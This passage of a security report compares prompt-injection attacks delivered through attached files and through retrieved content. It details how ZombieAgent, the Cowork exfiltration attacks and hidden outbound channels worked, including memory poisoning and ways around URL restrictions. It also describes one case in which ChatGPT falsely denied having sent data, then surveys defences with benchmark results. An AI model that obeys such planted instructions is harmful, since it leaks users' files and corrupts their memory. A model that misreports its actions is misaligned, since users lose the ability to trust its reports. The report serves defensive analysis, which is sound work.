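| Adopted a conflicting objective | 7.0% | not reported |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

In the direct attacks behind these figures, the user is the attacker. In one example, a user talks a medical assistant into opening another patient's records. In another, a shopping agent knows that the user is 14 years old, and the user tries to make it buy a gun. The competition measured whether the agent would keep to its developer's policies when its own user was trying to break them. In an inline attack, the user is the victim and does not know the payload is there, so these figures do not show that retrieved content is far more dangerous than content in the user's message.

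The result is also the opposite of that in *ASPI*, where most models pursued a goal far more often when it appeared in the user's message than in a tool result. The two findings are compatible because text in the user's message benefits from the user's authority only when the user is entitled to what it asks for. A user may ask to book an expensive hotel, so a model that thinks the request comes from the user has little reason to refuse. But a 14-year-old may not buy a gun, and the developer's instructions outrank the user's. An attacker who uses an attachment would therefore do best to choose a goal the user is entitled to request, such as a change to the user's own calendar.

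The participants' choices may also have affected the gap. They could try both kinds of attack and improve their payloads after seeing the agent's response, so the two groups of attempts may differ in scenario, skill and effort. Comparing the overall indirect rate of 27.1% with the roughly 3% in the 2026 competition doesn't measure progress, because the later competition had newer models and different scenarios, usually required concealment and counted unsubmitted drafts.

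Under both Zou and colleagues' definition and McHugh's model, a payload in an attached or retrieved file counts as indirect prompt injection because the instructions are in untrusted data.

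## Attacks shown on deployed assistants, and what each channel exposed

ZombieAgent, a set of attacks on ChatGPT that the security company Radware (2026) announced on 8 January, used both channels. One version put the payload in an email that ChatGPT read through a Gmail connector, and another put it in a file that the victim uploaded. Both sent private data to the attacker. The uploaded file could also change ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI's rules prevented the email from doing, so the inline attack had longer-lasting effects.

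### ZombieAgent

The attack built on ShadowLeak, an earlier Radware finding about ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which spends 5 to 30 minutes gathering material for a report. In *ShadowLeak*, a user connects Deep Research to Gmail and asks it to search the day's emails for information about a new employee. One of those emails, sent by the attacker, makes the agent find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox, add them to a URL, and open it, which sends the details to the attacker's server.

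The agent refused Radware's first attempts, including one that presented the transfer as the user's own request. Radware rewrote the email over several rounds until the attack worked every time in repeated tests, though Radware doesn't say how many tests it ran. It told OpenAI about the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it could no longer add stolen data to them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how the new attack got round this restriction. The attacker supplied a large set of fixed addresses in advance, and ChatGPT opened them unaltered in an order that spelled out the data.

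In the email version, the attacker sends the payload to someone who has connected Gmail to ChatGPT. When the user later asks for help with anything in Gmail, ChatGPT reads the inbox, follows the instructions in the attacker's email and sends the data out before the user sees a reply. Radware calls this a zero-click attack.

In the file version, the attacker shares a poisoned file with one or more people. The attack starts when a recipient uploads the file to ChatGPT, so Radware calls it one-click. Radware got data out through OpenAI's servers, as it had in the email version, and also through images that ChatGPT displayed.

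Across all versions of the attack, Radware lists emails, Google Drive files, GitHub code, past chats and saved memories as data at risk. It demonstrated the attacks mainly on Gmail and doesn't separately list the data at risk from the file version. It told OpenAI that an improved variant succeeded 100% of the time, without stating which channel that variant used or how many trials it ran. The report therefore doesn't show whether the email or the file worked more often, or whether either exposed more of the account at the moment of attack.

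### How the file and the email worked together

ChatGPT's memory stores facts about the user and carries them into new chats. OpenAI had two rules to keep attackers from exploiting this feature. Once ChatGPT had used a connector, it could not use memory in the same chat, so an email read through a connector could not plant a memory. ChatGPT also would not open an attacker's link that came from memory.

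Radware found that neither rule covered an uploaded file. The file made ChatGPT save two instructions to memory. One was to read an email with a particular subject whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in it. The other was to save any sensitive information the user shared. ChatGPT was allowed to read memory and then use a connector, so each new message could trigger the attack again, even in a new chat. The rule against opening links from memory didn't apply because the links came from the email.

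This attack needed both channels. The upload delivered the standing instruction inline, and the pre-positioned email supplied the rest of the payload. ChatGPT looked for the email by its subject, so the email didn't have to match the user's question, as planted content usually must.

An attacker who can change an assistant's memory may not need to steal data to harm the user. Radware altered a user's stored medical history and got ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice based on it. Restricting outgoing links would not have prevented this.

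Radware also described how the email version could spread. The payload makes ChatGPT collect addresses from the inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which emails the same payload to each address. The attack would continue only through recipients who use ChatGPT with a connected mailbox.

Radware first reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. After the fix, ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it in the chat. For an uploaded file, the protection would depend on whether ChatGPT counts a link inside the file as supplied by the user.

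### A folder of confidential files in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. It can read a folder that the user selects, and it runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from the user's own. Two days after Anthropic released it as a research preview in January 2026, the security company PromptArmor published an attack on it. The demonstration in PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* has five steps:

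1. The user gives Cowork access to a folder of property appraisals and loan estimates.
2. The user uploads a Word document found online. It looks like a skill, but it also contains a payload in tiny white text.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill.
4. Claude opens the document, follows the payload and uploads the largest available file to the attacker's Anthropic account.
5. The attacker reads the file from that account.

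The virtual machine blocked connections to almost every outside address but allowed Anthropic's API. The payload supplied credentials for the attacker's Anthropic account, so the file went to that account over a permitted connection. Cowork did not ask the user to approve the upload. The stolen file, a loan estimate, contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

PromptArmor ran this attack on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test on the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, a user uploaded a malicious technical guide and Cowork leaked customer records. Both attacks worked, but PromptArmor gives no success rates. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had reported the weakness in Claude's ordinary chat product before Cowork existed, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

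In PromptArmor's version, the user uploaded the file, so the delivery was inline. But Claude opened the document with a tool, so the text probably entered the context as a tool result. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the malicious file was in the user's workspace folder, which would make the delivery pre-positioned. The folder and the permitted connection were the same in both accounts, so the attacker could steal the same files either way.

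Two days after PromptArmor's report, TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine. Anthropic explained the fix in a late May post, which Willison (2026) connected to the January finding. Software inside the virtual machine now checks each request to Anthropic's API and rejects it unless it carries the credentials Anthropic issued for that session. Anthropic had treated its list of permitted addresses as a filter on destinations, but now regards every function available at a permitted address as a possible way for data to leave.

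### Prompts that the victim pastes

An attacker can also deliver a malicious prompt inline, without a file. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a victim who copies a prompt from a website and pastes it into ChatGPT. The website might advertise the prompt as a productivity aid or a trick for unlocking paid features, which would also explain why the text looks odd.

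From then on, each new message in the chat could leak. ChatGPT's code environment blocked ordinary internet connections but still looked up domain names, and the researchers sent information out through those lookups. Depending on the prompt, the attacker could receive the user's words, text from uploaded files or ChatGPT's conclusions about them, such as a short summary of a contract, which may be more valuable to an attacker than the contract itself.

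Check Point Research also built the attack into a custom GPT that posed as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results and described some symptoms, the attacker's server received the patient's identity and ChatGPT's medical assessment. The PDF was harmless. The builder had put the payload in the custom GPT's configuration. This attack fits neither channel well, because the user did not supply the payload and ChatGPT did not have to fetch it from an outside source.

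OpenAI had already found the underlying problem on its own and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, before Check Point Research published the details on 30 March.

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to paste and run it in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step had Claude read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs.

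Anthropic calls this direct injection because the instructions came through the user. The employee was the victim, though, so the attack also fits the definition of inline indirect injection. The high success rate is consistent with *ASPI*, in which most models often pursued an attacker's goal that appeared in the user's message. But Anthropic repeated a single prompt it already knew worked, so 96% is not an estimate of the success rate for pasted prompts in general.

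The same payload then changed delivery channels by accident when Anthropic's staff shared it in Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack, so text that an employee had pasted was now in a data source where an agent could retrieve it. Anthropic added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the text.

### An action that Copilot Cowork did not need approval for

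Microsoft's Copilot Cowork runs in the cloud and has the same access to Microsoft 365 as its user. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) lists sending email, posting in Teams, changing the calendar and reorganising shared folders among Cowork's capabilities. Cowork also loads skills automatically from the user's OneDrive.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) describes an attack in which the user uploads a skill found online and later asks for a recap of the week's work. The skill makes Copilot collect download links for the user's recent files, and anyone with a link can download the file. Copilot then sends the user a Teams message containing images from the attacker's website, with the download links included in the image addresses. When the user opens the message, Teams requests the images, which sends the links to the attacker.

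According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Cowork asks permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams. PromptArmor found that it did not ask when the user was the only recipient, and users had no setting to change this. Such a message can still be unsafe because of what it loads when the user opens it, even though nobody else receives it.

The attack succeeded in all five trials, though the true rate could be as low as 48% at 95% confidence. The payload took up 5 of the skill's 81 lines. PromptArmor first let Microsoft's software choose between two Claude models, then selected the more advanced one, Opus 4.7, which leaked more documents because it searched for recent work more thoroughly.

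This delivery was pre-positioned because the victim had uploaded the skill to OneDrive, and Copilot loaded it from there when it selected the skill as relevant. PromptArmor's guide warns that anyone else who can write to a user's OneDrive could also plant a skill there.

PromptArmor reported another flaw in the same product on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the problem. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a user who attaches a harmless contract and proposal and asks Copilot to compare them using a skill found online. A script in the skill produces a real comparison but also connects to the attacker, who can then read emails, files and chat history. The stop button did not end the connection. The attack ran as program code and did not depend on the model obeying injected text, although PromptArmor says a prompt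 injection could have exploited the same flaw.

### Comparing the exposure

The table covers what the researchers demonstrated, which may be less than an attacker could have done.

| Attack | Data in reach | What the assistant did | What the user could see | What remained after the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZombieAgent, email | The mailbox, with other connected services also at risk | Opened links that carried data out | Nothing until the data had gone | The email, unless the user deleted it |
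| ZombieAgent, file | Private data in the account, and later chats through memory | Opened links and changed memory | A file that looked legitimate | Instructions in memory |
| Claude Cowork, uploaded file | The folder the user had selected | Uploaded a file to the attacker's account | The command, if the user expanded its entry | No lasting change demonstrated |
| ChatGPT, pasted prompt | Later messages and uploads in the same chat | Sent data from the code environment | The pasted prompt, but no warning | No lasting change demonstrated |
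| Copilot Cowork, skill | Files the user could open in SharePoint and OneDrive | Sent the user a message that leaked links | That Copilot had sent a message, but not its contents | The skill and the message |

Each product's permissions determined what data an attack could reach. On the user's computer, Claude Cowork's virtual machine could access only the folder the user had selected and a settings folder, so the January attack could not take a document from elsewhere on the disk. Copilot Cowork could read almost anything its user could.

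The product's interface affected what users could see more than the channel did. A Claude Cowork user could have expanded the log entry and found the upload, but would have had to recognise it as malicious. Anthropic had advised users to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor, quoting Willison, objected that it is unfair to ask this of non-programmers. In Copilot Cowork, users could not read the message's contents in the task log, and opening the message in Teams triggered the leak.

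In Check Point Research's demonstration, the user asked whether the medical data had been sent anywhere, and ChatGPT falsely replied that it had not. Check Point Research explains that the model treated its code environment as unable to send data out, so it did not recognise the transfer. For the same reason, ChatGPT never showed the dialog where users normally approve sending data to another service.

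An approval dialog doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the action. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often users would approve malicious ones.

PromptArmor points out that Copilot Cowork users can schedule a recurring task, such as a weekly recap, which would run a poisoned skill repeatedly with nobody watching. A pasted prompt doesn't persist beyond its chat unless it can write to memory, a file or a schedule. A custom GPT's instructions also persist, because they apply whenever someone starts a new chat with it.

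### Does an attachment expose only the current chat?

A poisoned attachment can endanger more than the conversation it is in, depending on the product that reads it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an injection can leak a chatbot's conversations, while the same injection in Cowork can take files, run commands and send messages. Both kinds of product accept attachments.

Willison calls the three conditions for data theft by prompt injection the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A poisoned attachment supplies the untrusted content. The other two conditions depend on the session's tools, permissions and memory.

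The expectation is roughly right for a chat with no connectors, no memory and no access to the user's files. Anthropic's ordinary chat product runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, and the container cannot reach the user's disk. Check Point Research's pasted prompt took data only from the chat it was in. But the attacker still received messages and files that the user added after pasting the prompt, and a single chat can contain a medical history.

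In Claude Cowork, an uploaded document led to the theft of a different file from the user's folder. In the ZombieAgent attack, one upload affected every later chat. Email is usually the riskier channel, but here files were riskier because OpenAI had blocked emails, but not files, from changing memory.

Memory can also expose earlier conversations without any file or connector. In July 2026, Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on Claude's ordinary chat product. Paul built a website that showed a payload only to Claude's page-fetching tool. Claude followed a series of links on the site, which revealed the user's name, home city and employer from its memory. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched. The payload was pre-positioned, but one in an attachment to the same chat would have had access to the same memory.

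The channels still differ in the access they require. An assistant that reads a poisoned email through a connector must have access to at least part of a mailbox, whereas an upload requires no access to anything else. Willison recounts a January 2026 case in which an email assistant called Superhuman AI read one poisoned email and leaked the contents of dozens of others. Uploading that email to a chat without connectors would not expose the mailbox. If the mailbox is connected and the product allows uploads and connectors in the same chat, the upload could expose the same messages.

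### Demonstrations and known harm

Researchers staged all of these attacks, so they are not evidence of real thefts. However, OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that thefts occurred before OpenAI's fix. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated", and the OECD warns that it does not represent its official views. Radware's report describes only demonstrations, so the entry is weak evidence that ZombieAgent had real victims.

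The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of malicious use of the ChatGPT flaw that Check Point Research found, and Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers. A lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because these attacks can be hard to detect. In ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, the data left from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's employer could not monitor the traffic. Anthropic notes that after a poisoned tool result causes a theft, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

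The demonstrations also give little evidence of how often an attack would succeed against a stranger. In ShadowLeak, Radware assumed that the inbox already contained the personal details and chose a request that would bring up both emails. PromptArmor had the victim upload the poisoned file and then ask for a task that used it. As in many benchmark tests, these choices skip the work of getting the payload to the victim and into the context. Radware and PromptArmor also sell security services, which gives them a reason to publish successes. Apart from Copilot Cowork's five trials, they don't report how many times they tried the finished attacks.

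## How defences differ between attached and retrieved content

A developer can check content before the assistant reads it, mark it as it enters the context, restrict what the assistant does next, and clean up after an attack. An attached file is easier to check and delete than a source that other people can edit. Limits on the assistant's actions work much the same on both channels, but most tests of defences put the payload in tool results, so there is less evidence about attachments.

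### Checking content before the assistant reads it

An application can scan an uploaded file once and keep the result, but a retrieved source can change after the scan. A company that indexes a shared drive can scan each document when adding it to the index, but has to scan it again after every edit. An application can check a live web page only when the assistant fetches it. The scanner also has to receive the same copy as the assistant. Ayush Paul's website showed its payload only to Claude's page-fetching tool, so a scanner that looked like an ordinary browser would have received a harmless page.

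Hidden text is easiest to find in the original file. Converting a PDF to plain text can discard information about which words a reader could see and where they were on the page. In *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of PDFs with hidden payloads, the PromptGuard classifier missed many payloads when it received only the extracted text. Detectors that used only the file's structure were also weak, because the benchmark paired the poisoned PDFs with similar harmless ones. A hybrid detector did better but struggled with some kinds of concealment absent from its training data. The benchmark did not test attackers who adapt to the detector. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents another method for finding hidden prompts in documents.

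An application that receives an upload has the original file and can run such a scan. A connector may return only the extracted text, which leaves less to check. On either channel, the scan misses a payload in visible text, such as an ordinary sentence on page 30 of a contract. Removing all invisible text can also make scanned PDFs unsearchable, because they often rely on an invisible text layer for search.

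Limiting who can write to a source helps only with pre-positioned delivery. A company can easily restrict who edits its internal handbook, but a sales team needs to receive email from strangers. The chatbot in *A Layered Security Framework* uses a knowledge base that can include product reviews and support tickets, so closing it to outsiders would remove material the chatbot needs. For attachments, the nearest equivalent is the user's decision about which files to trust.

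Developers can also try to stop a planted document from ranking well in a search. Chang, Bao and colleagues examine three ways to do this: rephrasing the user's query, rejecting text that looks improbable as language, and masking some of its tokens. None of these affects an attached file that enters the context whole.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting changes the appearance of untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) describe three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with a special character. Encoding converts the document to a format such as base64, which the model has to decode. In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow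 any instructions in the marked text.

Hines and colleagues tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 synthetic documents whose payloads told the model to reply with a single keyword. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, delimiting cut the attack success rate by about half. When the task was to summarise the document, datamarking reduced the rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to 0.0%. Datamarking did not harm performance on four standard language tasks, but encoding did on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which made decoding mistakes, so the researchers recommended encoding only for the most capable models. They advised against delimiting because the more effective defences are also easy to implement. They also warned that an attacker who learns the markers could insert their own.

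Later results are much weaker. *AgentShield* (2026) reports 512 runs per model, with and without delimiting, on four tool-using models. On three, delimiting made no difference or increased attack success. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested spotlighting against payloads that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. Spotlighting changed the attack success rate from 23.2% to 22.1% on DeepSeek V3.1 and from 17.4% to 17.5% on Kimi K2.5. The cruder payloads used in 2024 probably explain part of the difference. But *AgentShield* tested only delimiting, so its results don't show that datamarking or encoding has stopped working.

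*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal reason why marking can't guarantee safety. Let *m* be any marking that never turns two different texts into the same one. For every model *M* that reads unmarked text *x*, there is a possible model *M*′ such that

*M*′(*m*(*x*)) = *M*(*x*)

A model can obey a payload even when the payload is marked, so marking protects the user only if the model in use respects the marks. A developer has to test whether it does.

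Marking might help more with attachments than with retrieved content, because it could separate a pasted contract from the typed request, which the user role does not do. Nobody appears to have tested this. Hines and colleagues placed their documents directly in the prompt, as an application does with an attachment, but they used the system role and had no retrieved version for comparison. (Moving the file into a mock tool call also creates a boundary, but it made models easier to manipulate in Gros and Gleave's tests.)

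Recording where text came from is a related defence. In *A Layered Security Framework*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues tag each part of the context as system, retrieved or user text. They rank retrieved text above user text, the reverse of the usual instruction hierarchy. Under this scheme, a contract would rank lowest if the user pasted it in and higher if the chatbot retrieved it. A record of who wrote the text would be more useful. A mail server can often supply the sender of an email, but for a PDF the application usually has a record only of who uploaded it.

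### Guard models

A guard is a separate, usually small, model that classifies text as an attack or as harmless. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested guards on 24 simulated business services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In each of 215 scenarios, the user makes a legitimate request, and an attacking model writes a payload for the content the assistant will read. With no guard, the attack success rate ranged from 32% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% on Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only scenarios in which an attack had at least partly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5.

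Dingeto and Leeney then tested five guards on 133 attacks from services that they had left out of the training data for their own guard, AgentRedGuard. PromptGuard 2 detected none of the attacks, WildGuard detected 1.5%, and Llama Guard 3 detected almost none. ProtectAI's classifier detected 9.8% but also flagged 13.6% of harmless tool results. AgentRedGuard, which was trained on tool results, detected 99.2% of the attacks and flagged none of 110 harmless results.

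Dingeto and Leeney attribute the failures to training on chat-style text instead of tool results. This is plausible, but AgentRedGuard also had the advantage of training on attacks from the same benchmark. It detected 85.5% and 90.0% of attacks written by two models that had not contributed to its training data. Dingeto and Leeney say it recognises surface features that these attacks share, such as fake audit notes. When they replayed successful attacks with the guard in place, the success rate fell from 86–88% to 10–11% on three models. The attacker could not rewrite the payloads to evade the guard, so a determined attacker might do better. Dingeto and Leeney work for StackOne Technologies, which released the guard.

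An attached contract looks like neither a chat message nor a short note in a sales database, so a guard trained on either could miss a payload in it. Length is another problem. AgentRedGuard reads up to 512 tokens at a time, so a contract of 60,000 tokens would take at least 118 passes. If each pass has an independent chance *f* of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless contract is

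1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>118</sup>

AgentRedGuard raised one false alarm on 404 synthetic harmless texts, a rate of about 0.25%. At that rate, about a quarter of harmless contracts would trigger it. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but a guard that is accurate on short tool results could still raise frequent false alarms on long files.

False alarms make the assistant less useful, whether the content is attached or retrieved. *AgentShield* reports that off-the-shelf classifiers flagged nearly all harmless Kurdish and Arabic content, which would make them useless to someone uploading an Arabic contract. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) compares how several defences affect usefulness. In each cell below, the first figure is the attack success rate, and the second is the share of users' tasks completed when there was no attack.

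| Defence | gpt-oss-120b | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% / 61.9% | 22.2% / 49.5% | 29.8% / 83.5% |
| Guard (DeBERTa classifier) | 4.1% / 39.2% | 5.3% / 34.0% | 6.3% / 37.1% |
| Spotlighting by delimiting | 23.3% / 70.1% | 13.2% / 50.5% | 25.1% / 80.4% |
| Repeating the user's request | 14.8% / 69.1% | 11.8% / 54.6% | 16.9% / 77.3% |
| Removing unneeded tools | 5.7% / 65.0% | 5.6% / 44.3% | 7.9% / 72.2% |
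| Parsing tool results, then checking them | 0.5% / 48.5% | 0.0% / 28.9% | 0.1% / 45.4% |

The guard stopped most attacks but cut Qwen3-32B's completion rate by more than half. Removing unneeded tools stopped nearly as many and lowered the completion rate much less. Parsing and checking the tool results stopped almost every attack, but the assistant also failed many ordinary tasks.

Some detectors read the model's internal state instead of the text. Gupta and Tembey compared five of these, placing every payload in the user's turn, where an attachment would be. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Attention Tracker, which measures whether the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, scored 0.949 on successful attacks against Qwen and 0.691 on unsuccessful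 ones. PIShield, trained to detect whether an injection is present, scored 0.637 on successful attacks and 0.898 on unsuccessful ones. So a detector can get a good overall score mainly by catching attacks that would have failed anyway.

These detectors need access to the model's internals, which a developer using a commercial API doesn't normally have. The untrusted content in the test also had a clear label, which a real upload may lack.

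### Removing a payload without losing the information around it

When a user asks for something harmful, the assistant can refuse. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that refusing isn't enough for indirect injection, because the user's request is legitimate and the assistant needs the data around the payload to fulfil it.

Sehwag and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested two defences on *ASPI*. Their prompt guard scanned user messages as well as tool results and replaced only the suspicious part of a message with a short notice. Their tool filter removed tools that the task did not seem to need, but always kept ask_user, which lets the model ask the user a question. The table shows attack success rates on the two models they tested.

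| Model and location of the attacker's goal | No defence | Prompt guard | Tool filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash: tool result | 2.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash: end of the user's request | 84.5% | 30.1% | 59.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash: user's clarification reply | 85.5% | 37.3% | 63.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash: ask_user answer | 35.7% | 27.0% | 23.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro: tool result | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
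| Gemini-3.1-Pro: end of the user's request | 74.7% | 30.4% | 54.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro: user's clarification reply | 82.8% | 34.3% | 56.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro: ask_user answer | 24.3% | 12.3% | 19.3% |

On Gemini-3-Flash, the guard cut successful attacks through the user's reply by more than half, but those through ask_user by only about a quarter. Suppose the assistant asks which yoga class the user means, and one sentence of the answer both names the class and asks for an email to a stranger. The guard can either delete the sentence, which removes the name of the class, or keep it and let the payload through. Sehwag and colleagues attribute the remaining successful attacks to this mixing of useful and malicious text, but they describe user replies as mixed too, so it doesn't fully explain why the guard worked better on those.

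The tool filter has a different weakness. If the user's task requires sending an email, the filter has to leave the email tool available, and the attacker can use it as well.

Both defences made the assistant less useful even without an attack. When the request was complete, Gemini-3-Flash finished 92.6% of tasks with no defence, 69.5% with the tool filter and 66.3% with the guard. When the model had to ask for a missing detail, it finished 55.2% with no defence, 49.2% with the tool filter and 24.7% with the guard, perhaps because the guard sometimes deleted the detail the user supplied.

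Scanning the user's message is valuable because a guard that scanned only tool results would have missed the experiment's most successful attacks. But contracts and forms are full of legitimate instructions to the reader, so a guard could make even more mistakes on an attached file than on a short reply.

Another approach is to have a second model clean the text before the assistant reads it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a "firewall" prompt that instructs this model to delete any injected request in a tool result that is unrelated to the user's task. An application could process an attachment the same way. However, the instruction would not cover a false price in a supplier's offer, because the price is what the user asked about.

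A defence can also achieve a low attack success rate by discarding the document. *MINE* (2026) tested defences against two payloads that matched the document's topic and were placed at opposite ends of it. Two existing defences, INDIRECT-PIA and MELON, kept attack success low, but the model answered only 6.2% of questions correctly with INDIRECT-PIA and 9.8% with MELON. The paper's own defence, which is designed to remove only the payload, let 4.8% of attacks succeed and kept accuracy at 85.5%. On longer documents, attack success against this defence rose to 23.2% and accuracy fell to 65.1%.

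Discarding attached text usually disrupts the user's task more than discarding retrieved text. A search may return 20 passages, and the assistant can often answer without one of them, but it cannot summarise an attached contract that the application has discarded.

### Limiting what the assistant does

A developer can restrict the actions a payload can cause even after it enters the context. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a shift towards enforcing rules outside the model, after it generates a tool call and before the call runs. The same rule applies whether the payload came from an upload or a mailbox.

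Limiting an assistant's tools may interfere less with the user's task when the content is an attachment. An assistant can summarise a contract without a tool for sending email, so removing that tool doesn't affect the task. An assistant asked to read the inbox and reply to customers needs that tool, and a payload in one of the emails could cause the assistant to misuse it. This advantage disappears if the user attaches a file in a chat with every connector switched on and asks for several jobs at once.

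Users can also set limits in their requests. Dingeto and Leeney tested two kinds of attack that tried to extend an authorised action, for example by changing extra fields in a record. When the user had set an explicit limit, such as updating only the description, these attacks succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on every model tested. The payloads were in retrieved content, but a user can set the same limit when attaching a file.

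A finer control is to check where an action sends data. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a system that decides this mostly from the user's request and from fields that the outside service fills in. It works roughly as follows:

1. The assistant proposes an action, such as sending an email.
2. The system extracts the destination, such as the recipient's address.
3. It allows the action if the user named that destination or a tool returned it in an identity field, such as the sender of an email.
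4. Otherwise, it refuses the action. A separate model can reconsider the refusal if the user seems to have delegated the choice of destination.

An email has a sender field that its body can't overwrite, but a contract has no equivalent field. If a user attaches a contract and asks the assistant to write to the supplier at the address on page one, that address is ordinary text that the attacker might have written. The system then has to refuse or rely on the separate model's judgement. Such checks may therefore interrupt legitimate requests more often when the requests start from attachments.

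Destination checks miss some attacks. One type of attack in AgentRedBench leaves the recipient unchanged and replaces the message. An attack on a job assessment may not need the assistant to take any action, because the damage is in its answer.

Asking the user to confirm an action works on both channels, but only if the application asks and the user pays attention. Copilot Cowork did not ask before messaging its own user, and Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests. An unexpected request to send an email may stand out more when the user has only asked for a summary of a file than when the assistant is already working through a mailbox. Confirmation requests also interrupt the user, and more often when the task has more steps.

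Restrictions on outgoing data can stop theft after the other defences have failed. They have to cover every way data can leave, and ZombieAgent got round a restriction on links by using addresses prepared in advance. Another attack in AgentRedBench gets the assistant to include a malicious link in its answer, and the user may then click the link. This could work with an attachment in a chat that has no connectors. Dingeto and Leeney suggest showing addresses as plain text, which makes the destination visible but removes the convenience of clickable links.

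The measured success rate of attacks against these defences can depend heavily on the scoring rule. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* reports a rate of 1.2% when an attack counted only if the assistant called the attacker's chosen tool with the details the attacker wanted, such as the recipient. When any use of that tool counted, the rate for the same runs was 21.7%. A user's legitimate task may call the same tool, so the looser rule can count ordinary work as an attack.

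### Cleaning up after an attack

After an inline attack, the user can delete the file and the conversation, but this may not remove every copy. ChatGPT Enterprise, for example, also sent uploaded text to a private search index. However, all the copies come from one upload, which the user can usually identify.

Pre-positioned content can be much harder to remove. A poisoned email may have been forwarded, and a shared document may exist in several folders. A search index may hold the same passage in two overlapping chunks. If the payload is on someone else's website, the company can block the page but can't delete it. Even discussing an attack can spread it, as Anthropic found when staff posted a payload in a Slack workspace that its agents could read.

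Saved memories make cleanup harder on both channels. The instruction in *MemoryDojo* was still present 19 sessions after the agent saved it, and ZombieAgent's uploaded file planted instructions that applied to later chats. Deleting the email or file would not remove the saved instructions. Clearing the assistant's whole memory would, but the user would lose everything useful in it.

A company also has to find out which conversations the payload reached. The log that Ahmed and colleagues propose records the session, the layer that reacted, the detection method, the response and the time. An investigator would also need to know which documents were retrieved, because other sessions may have read the same ones without triggering a defence.

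Spotlighting doesn't alert anyone to an attack, and cleanup can't begin until someone notices it. *AgentShield* therefore combined spotlighting with a detector that uses deception to reveal when an attacker has taken control of an agent. The combination detected 71.9% of attacks in a test on GPT-4o-mini.

### Layered defences and attackers who adapt

Developers usually combine defences because each one misses some attacks. Ahmed and colleagues tested a combination of three layers on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all old models. The first layer screens what the user types, using known attack phrases and a classifier. The second tags text with its source and scans retrieved passages. The third checks the answer for signs of an attack, such as leaked system instructions.

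| Layers in use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 71.4% |
| Input screening | 44.2% |
| Source tags and passage scanning | 51.8% |
| Output checks | 38.6% |
| Source tags, passage scanning and output checks | 22.4% |
| All three layers | 11.3% |

If each layer, whatever the others did, let through the same share of attacks as it did alone, the rate with all three would be

71.4% × (44.2 / 71.4) × (51.8 / 71.4) × (38.6 / 71.4) ≈ 17.3%

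The measured 11.3% is better than that. Ahmed and colleagues go further and claim that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones, but their figures contradict this, because the separate reductions add up to 79.6 percentage points and the combined reduction is 60.1.

In 184 of the test set's 284 attacks, the attacker was the user. The other 100 used retrieved content, and none used an attached file. If an application passed a file's text through the input screen, the text would be checked more thoroughly than a retrieved passage, which the second layer compares with a shorter list of phrases. If the screen covered only typed text, the file would get neither check.

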